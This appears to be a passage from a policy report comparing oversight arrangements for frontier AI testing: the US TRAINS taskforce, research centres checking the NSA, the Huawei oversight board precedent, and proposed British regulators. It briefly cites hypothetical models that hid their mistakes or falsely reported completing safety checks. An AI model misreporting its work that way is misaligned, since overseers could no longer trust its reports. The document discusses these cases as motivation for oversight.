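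A month later the institute set up the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) to coordinate this work. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its first members. The institute chaired it, and the other members were experts from the defence department (including the NSA), the homeland security department, the National Institutes of Health, and the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories. They were to develop tests and assess risks together.

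If a model gave the institute's staff a detailed answer about nuclear material and they couldn't tell whether it was correct, they could ask a colleague with the right clearance at an Energy Department laboratory. The colleague could tell them that the answer was dangerous without explaining why. The institute would still deal with the developer and decide what to publish.

The taskforce gave a civilian institute access to classified knowledge at little cost, since the agencies already employed the experts. It also meant that the NSA, which wants advanced models for its own operations, was not the only body evaluating them. But it gave nobody outside government a right to see the results, and its listed subjects were mostly weapons, cyberattacks and infrastructure, with little on societal harms.

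The institute's authority also depended on the president. By May 2026 TRAINS had grown to more than ten agencies, and the institute still led it. A month later Trump's executive order gave the NSA's director the decision on covered models and made NIST one of the bodies that others consult. The officials who wanted security agencies to lead got their way without abolishing the taskforce.

### Research centres that check the NSA

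In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy think tank, proposed two fixes to the order. In the Federation's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to catch an error.

IAPS, another think tank, instead reads the order to mean that agencies first settle the process and threshold, in consultation with NIST and others, and the NSA's director then decides which models qualify. This would give the NSA less control over the standard, but its decisions would still have no outside check.

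Liu first proposes that the defence department appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. Universities, nonprofits and companies run these centres for the government. There are 42 of them, sponsored by 12 agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*. Liu names four candidates, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. They already have secure buildings and experience with AI and cybersecurity, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers.

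Cleared officials would still make the final decision. Liu compares this with FedRAMP, the programme in which outside assessors examine cloud computing services before federal agencies authorize them. Cloud companies generally pay their own assessors, which creates a conflict of interest that Liu's version would avoid.

A second assessor can help even when the first is honest and competent. Suppose the classified benchmark has 100 tasks and the threshold is 60%. A model that can solve 65% of such tasks on average will still score below the threshold about 12% of the time by chance. If a research centre ran another 100 tasks and the government pooled the results, the chance of the model scoring below the threshold would fall to about 6%. More tasks won't help if the benchmark measures the wrong skill, so the centre would also need permission to criticize its design.

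The centres would be more independent of AI companies than of the NSA. The NSA is part of the defence department, which would choose the assessors, and the NSA sponsors the computing centre on Liu's list. The Congressional Research Service writes that a centre's long-term relationship with its sponsor is "presumed" to help it give objective advice. But the same relationship could make a centre reluctant to embarrass the agency that funds it.

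The Federation of American Scientists has also proposed a research centre under the Commerce Department, in *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. No intelligence agency would sponsor it, but the government would have to build it from scratch. Its duties would include helping American companies remain the world's trusted suppliers of AI, which could make it reluctant to publish bad news about their models.

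The order has no public criteria for choosing "trusted partners", the organizations that get early access to covered models. Liu's second proposal is for NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria based on what an organization does. A small water company could then see whether it qualified, and complain if officials turned it down while accepting a similar but better-connected company. This would take few resources, and the criteria need not reveal anything useful to an attacker.

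Liu admits that outside assessment would take time and money but considers both manageable. The time is likely to cause more opposition than the money, because David Sacks defended the 30-day review as short enough for companies to release on schedule. If a research centre took ten of those days, the NSA would lose a third of its time with the model. The centre could avoid most of the delay by checking the benchmark before any model arrived.

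Both proposals leave the order's cyber threshold in place, so Heron, the hypothetical model that hid its mistakes but was bad at hacking, would still not be covered, however carefully a research centre checked its score.

### The Huawei Oversight Board

Britain has had a board, led by an intelligence agency, that published critical reports on secret testing. The testing took place at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre, which opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Its staff looked for flaws in equipment that Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications company, sold to British phone and internet networks. Huawei owned and funded the centre, but its staff were independent of the company, according to Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*. The staff needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers.

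A UK Government review recommended a small oversight board to assess the centre's performance and check its independence from Huawei's headquarters. The board began work in 2014. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* lists its members:

- The chief executive of GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as chair, and its technical director.
- A senior executive from Huawei's headquarters, as deputy chair, and two managers from Huawei's British business.
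- The managing director of the evaluation centre.
- Officials from the Cabinet Office, the Home Office and the department then responsible for telecommunications.
- Security chiefs from the network companies BT and Vodafone.

The board had no MPs, academics or consumer groups on it. It tried to reach consensus, but GCHQ had the final say. Each year security-cleared auditors from Ernst & Young checked whether the centre could work without interference from Huawei. The NCSC assessed the quality of the technical work.

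#### What the reports disclosed

The board's first report gave Huawei "a clean bill of health", in the words of The Register (2015). In 2017 the board concluded that the centre had met its obligation to provide assurance that risks to national security had been sufficiently mitigated, according to the summary of *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre*. The board lowered its level of assurance in 2018.

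The *HCSEC Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* offered "only limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks, and found that Huawei had made no material progress on the problems reported a year earlier. The board published technical detail to justify its lower confidence and to warn network companies that had no seat on the board. Converge Digest reported that in 2020 the board disclosed a flaw of "national significance" in equipment already in use.

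The HCSEC Oversight Board decided in 2018, and again in each of the next three years, that its report needed no confidential annex. So the public could read the board's full analysis, although the underlying audits stayed confidential. But the board published by choice, and its 2019 and 2021 reports carry a notice that their contents are exempt from the Freedom of Information Act.

#### What changed as a result

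Huawei fixed many of the specific flaws, including serious faults in equipment that connected customers to the network. Another problem was an old operating system whose supplier was ending mainstream support. By the end of 2019, 17% of the affected circuit boards had been updated or replaced. During 2020, Huawei and the network companies dealt with another 35%, and 23% reached the end of their supported life, leaving 25% still to be dealt with.

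Another improvement was in "binary equivalence", the ability to show that the software running in a network comes from the source code the testers inspected. Without it, a company could pass the test with one program and sell another. AI testers have a similar problem if a developer changes a model after they have examined it.

The deeper faults remained, and the board found no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's engineering during 2020. In January 2020 ministers still relied on the centre's work as one of the conditions for using the company's equipment. They changed course in July, after the United States tightened its sanctions, because the NCSC doubted that it could still get enough assurance about some products. The government then announced that networks would have to remove Huawei from 5G by 2027. The board's reports did not directly cause this decision, which was the government's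 most important one about Huawei.

#### Using the same model for AI

A similar board could report on AISI's classified tests or on the NSA's benchmark. As a hypothetical example, it might publish that testers had examined 20 models in a year and found serious faults in six, and that developers had fixed four of the six. Such figures would not help an attacker, and they would give legislators something to ask about. Publishing them would meet part of Hickok's demand for public information about a classified process.

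The Huawei precedent works best for exposing a company's failures. GCHQ had little reason to hide faults in Huawei's equipment, whereas the NSA might want to protect a model it was using for its own operations. A board could not deal with that conflict of interest if the NSA chaired it and had the final say in disagreements. An AI board would need an independent chair and some security-cleared members who worked for neither the government nor a developer.

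Huawei also had a strong reason to cooperate, because it wanted to sell equipment to British networks. Even so, the auditors found that in 2020 it delivered hardware late for six of nine requests, and they had reported late deliveries in previous years too. The evaluation centre employed about 40 people to examine one company's products, and aimed to check each relevant product every two years. That would be far too slow for AI, since developers often replace a model within months.

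### A British regulator that could stop a release

The Huawei board could only advise the government, but in November 2026 MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked for a body that could act. Their report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises AISI but points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government and a company disagree about safety.

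The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from AISI. According to the Society for Computers and Law, developers assured MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But each company sets its own safety threshold and judges whether its models meet it. The new regulator could require independent checks of a developer's claims, pause risky training or testing, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service.

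Under the committee's plan, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. Chauncey Starr wanted much the same division between engineers and elected officials for nuclear power. In the invented example from earlier, a model falsely reported completing a safety check in 12 of 400 tasks. AISI could pass that finding to the regulator, which would compare the 3% failure rate with the limit ministers had set. The regulator could then stop the release and publish its reasons without publishing the test.

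ControlAI, a campaign group, wants AISI to become the regulator. This would keep two public bodies from competing for the same few experts. But AISI would then rule on the results of its own tests, which is the concentration of authority that Liu objects to in the NSA's case. Developers might also be less willing to give AISI unprotected models if it could use its findings to block a release.

A separate regulator would still depend heavily on AISI's research. If AISI didn't test for bias, the regulator would have to find evidence about bias elsewhere or do without it.

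The committee also acknowledges that companies in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. The regulator could keep an American model off the British market but could not stop its training in California. If the US government told a developer to withhold a model, as it did in September 2026, a British law requiring access would force the company to choose which government to obey, and Britain might have to do without the model. Banning an open-weight model would be harder still, because people could already have copies.

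Some of the committee's other recommendations would make it harder to hide problems, without giving outsiders access to every test. Companies would have to report incidents and near misses, and whistleblowers would have protected channels. Former employees told MPs that contracts and the risk of losing money discouraged staff from raising concerns. A regulator that relied only on what companies chose to report would never hear some of those concerns.

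### An oversight body for wider harms

The Joint Committee on Human Rights started from the people AI affects. After receiving more than 70 written submissions, it reported in September 2026 on harms that mostly fall outside a security remit: sexualized deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners, and software that flags workers for discipline without good cause.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants an independent body, established by law, to monitor such harms and be the central place to raise concerns about AI. The body would set codes of practice and transparency requirements and punish companies that break them. Parliament would ban some uses of AI after a public consultation and require prior approval for others that pose a high risk to human rights. The committee also wants developers to take more responsibility, because they can often pass liability to the less powerful organizations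 that use their systems.

Such a body could take on the bias work that AISI dropped. Open Rights Group, a privacy campaign group, has called for a similar watchdog that is accountable to Parliament and can block deployments and require audits, according to MLex's *UK urged to create independent AI watchdog by privacy campaign group* (2026).

Ludlam and colleagues report a worry in the technology sector that excessive regulation could stifle innovation, partly because AI products keep changing after release. These changes could soon make an approval out of date. The business committee's plan partly addresses this problem by requiring a new assessment when a system's abilities, safeguards or use change substantially. Reassessment would protect the public better than a single approval but would cost developers and regulators more.

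Existing regulators told the committee that limited funding is another obstacle, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. A new body could help regulators share expertise but could also take their specialists.

Neither committee's summary mentions AISI's classified work with MI5. A regulator with power over developers could not see MI5's assessments unless Parliament gave it access.

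### The British government's response

The reply to the human rights committee was due on 14 November, but Ludlam and her colleagues still described it as expected in an article dated 17 November. The usual two months for replying to the business committee's report end on 18 January 2027.

Before MPs on 30 November, Andy Burnham proposed requiring developers to be open about risks and report incidents, and having independent experts assess how well they manage those risks, according to IBTimes UK. His other two safeguards were human control of AI and benefits for the public. His proposals on reporting and independent assessment overlap with the business committee's recommendations. But IBTimes UK's account includes no new regulator or power to stop a release.

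The business committee supports an international agreement, as Burnham does, but warned that negotiating one must not delay protection at home.

British ministers have promised legislation before. The Society for Computers and Law reported that the Labour government told a parliamentary committee it would consult on binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, press reports then suggested that a bill would make voluntary safety commitments binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, operating at some distance from ministers. As late as 8 July 2025, the technology minister Feryal Clark told an MP that the government would introduce AI legislation, according to Parallel Parliament.

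Ten days later Clark answered a question asking Kyle whether he planned to give AISI statutory powers. She said the government believed existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. The word "most" leaves room for separate rules on the most advanced models, but Britain still had no such law when the business committee reported in November 2026.

### How the options compare

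The table compares the arrangements as their supporters designed them. The entry for an AI oversight board assumes that the board would follow the Huawei precedent closely.

| Option | Risks covered | What the public would see | Independence | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAINS and the 2024 division of labour | Mainly weapons, cyberattack and infrastructure, with some testing of autonomy | Whatever the institute chose to publish | Civilian chair, but under the president's control | None over developers |
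| Research centres that check the NSA | Cyber capability | Criteria for trusted partners, but probably not test results | Independent of developers, but tied to the defence department | Advises cleared officials |
| AI board on the Huawei model | Security risks chosen by the NCSC | Annual report on faults and progress | Includes companies, but GCHQ has the final say | Advises the National Security Adviser |
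| Regulator separate from AISI | Severe risks and other harms that ministers define | Who sets the limits and on what evidence | Separate from AISI, but ministers set the limits | Can pause, ban or suspend |
| Statutory human rights body | Discrimination, loss of privacy and other harms to rights | How and when organizations use AI in important decisions | Independent by law | Can set codes and impose sanctions |

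The first three options could begin without a new law, so successive governments could adopt or drop them quickly. Britain could set up an AI oversight board while Parliament considered a regulator, and the board's reports might show which legal powers the regulator needed. In the United States, NIST could start with the criteria for trusted partners, since that work requires neither access to a model nor the release of classified results.
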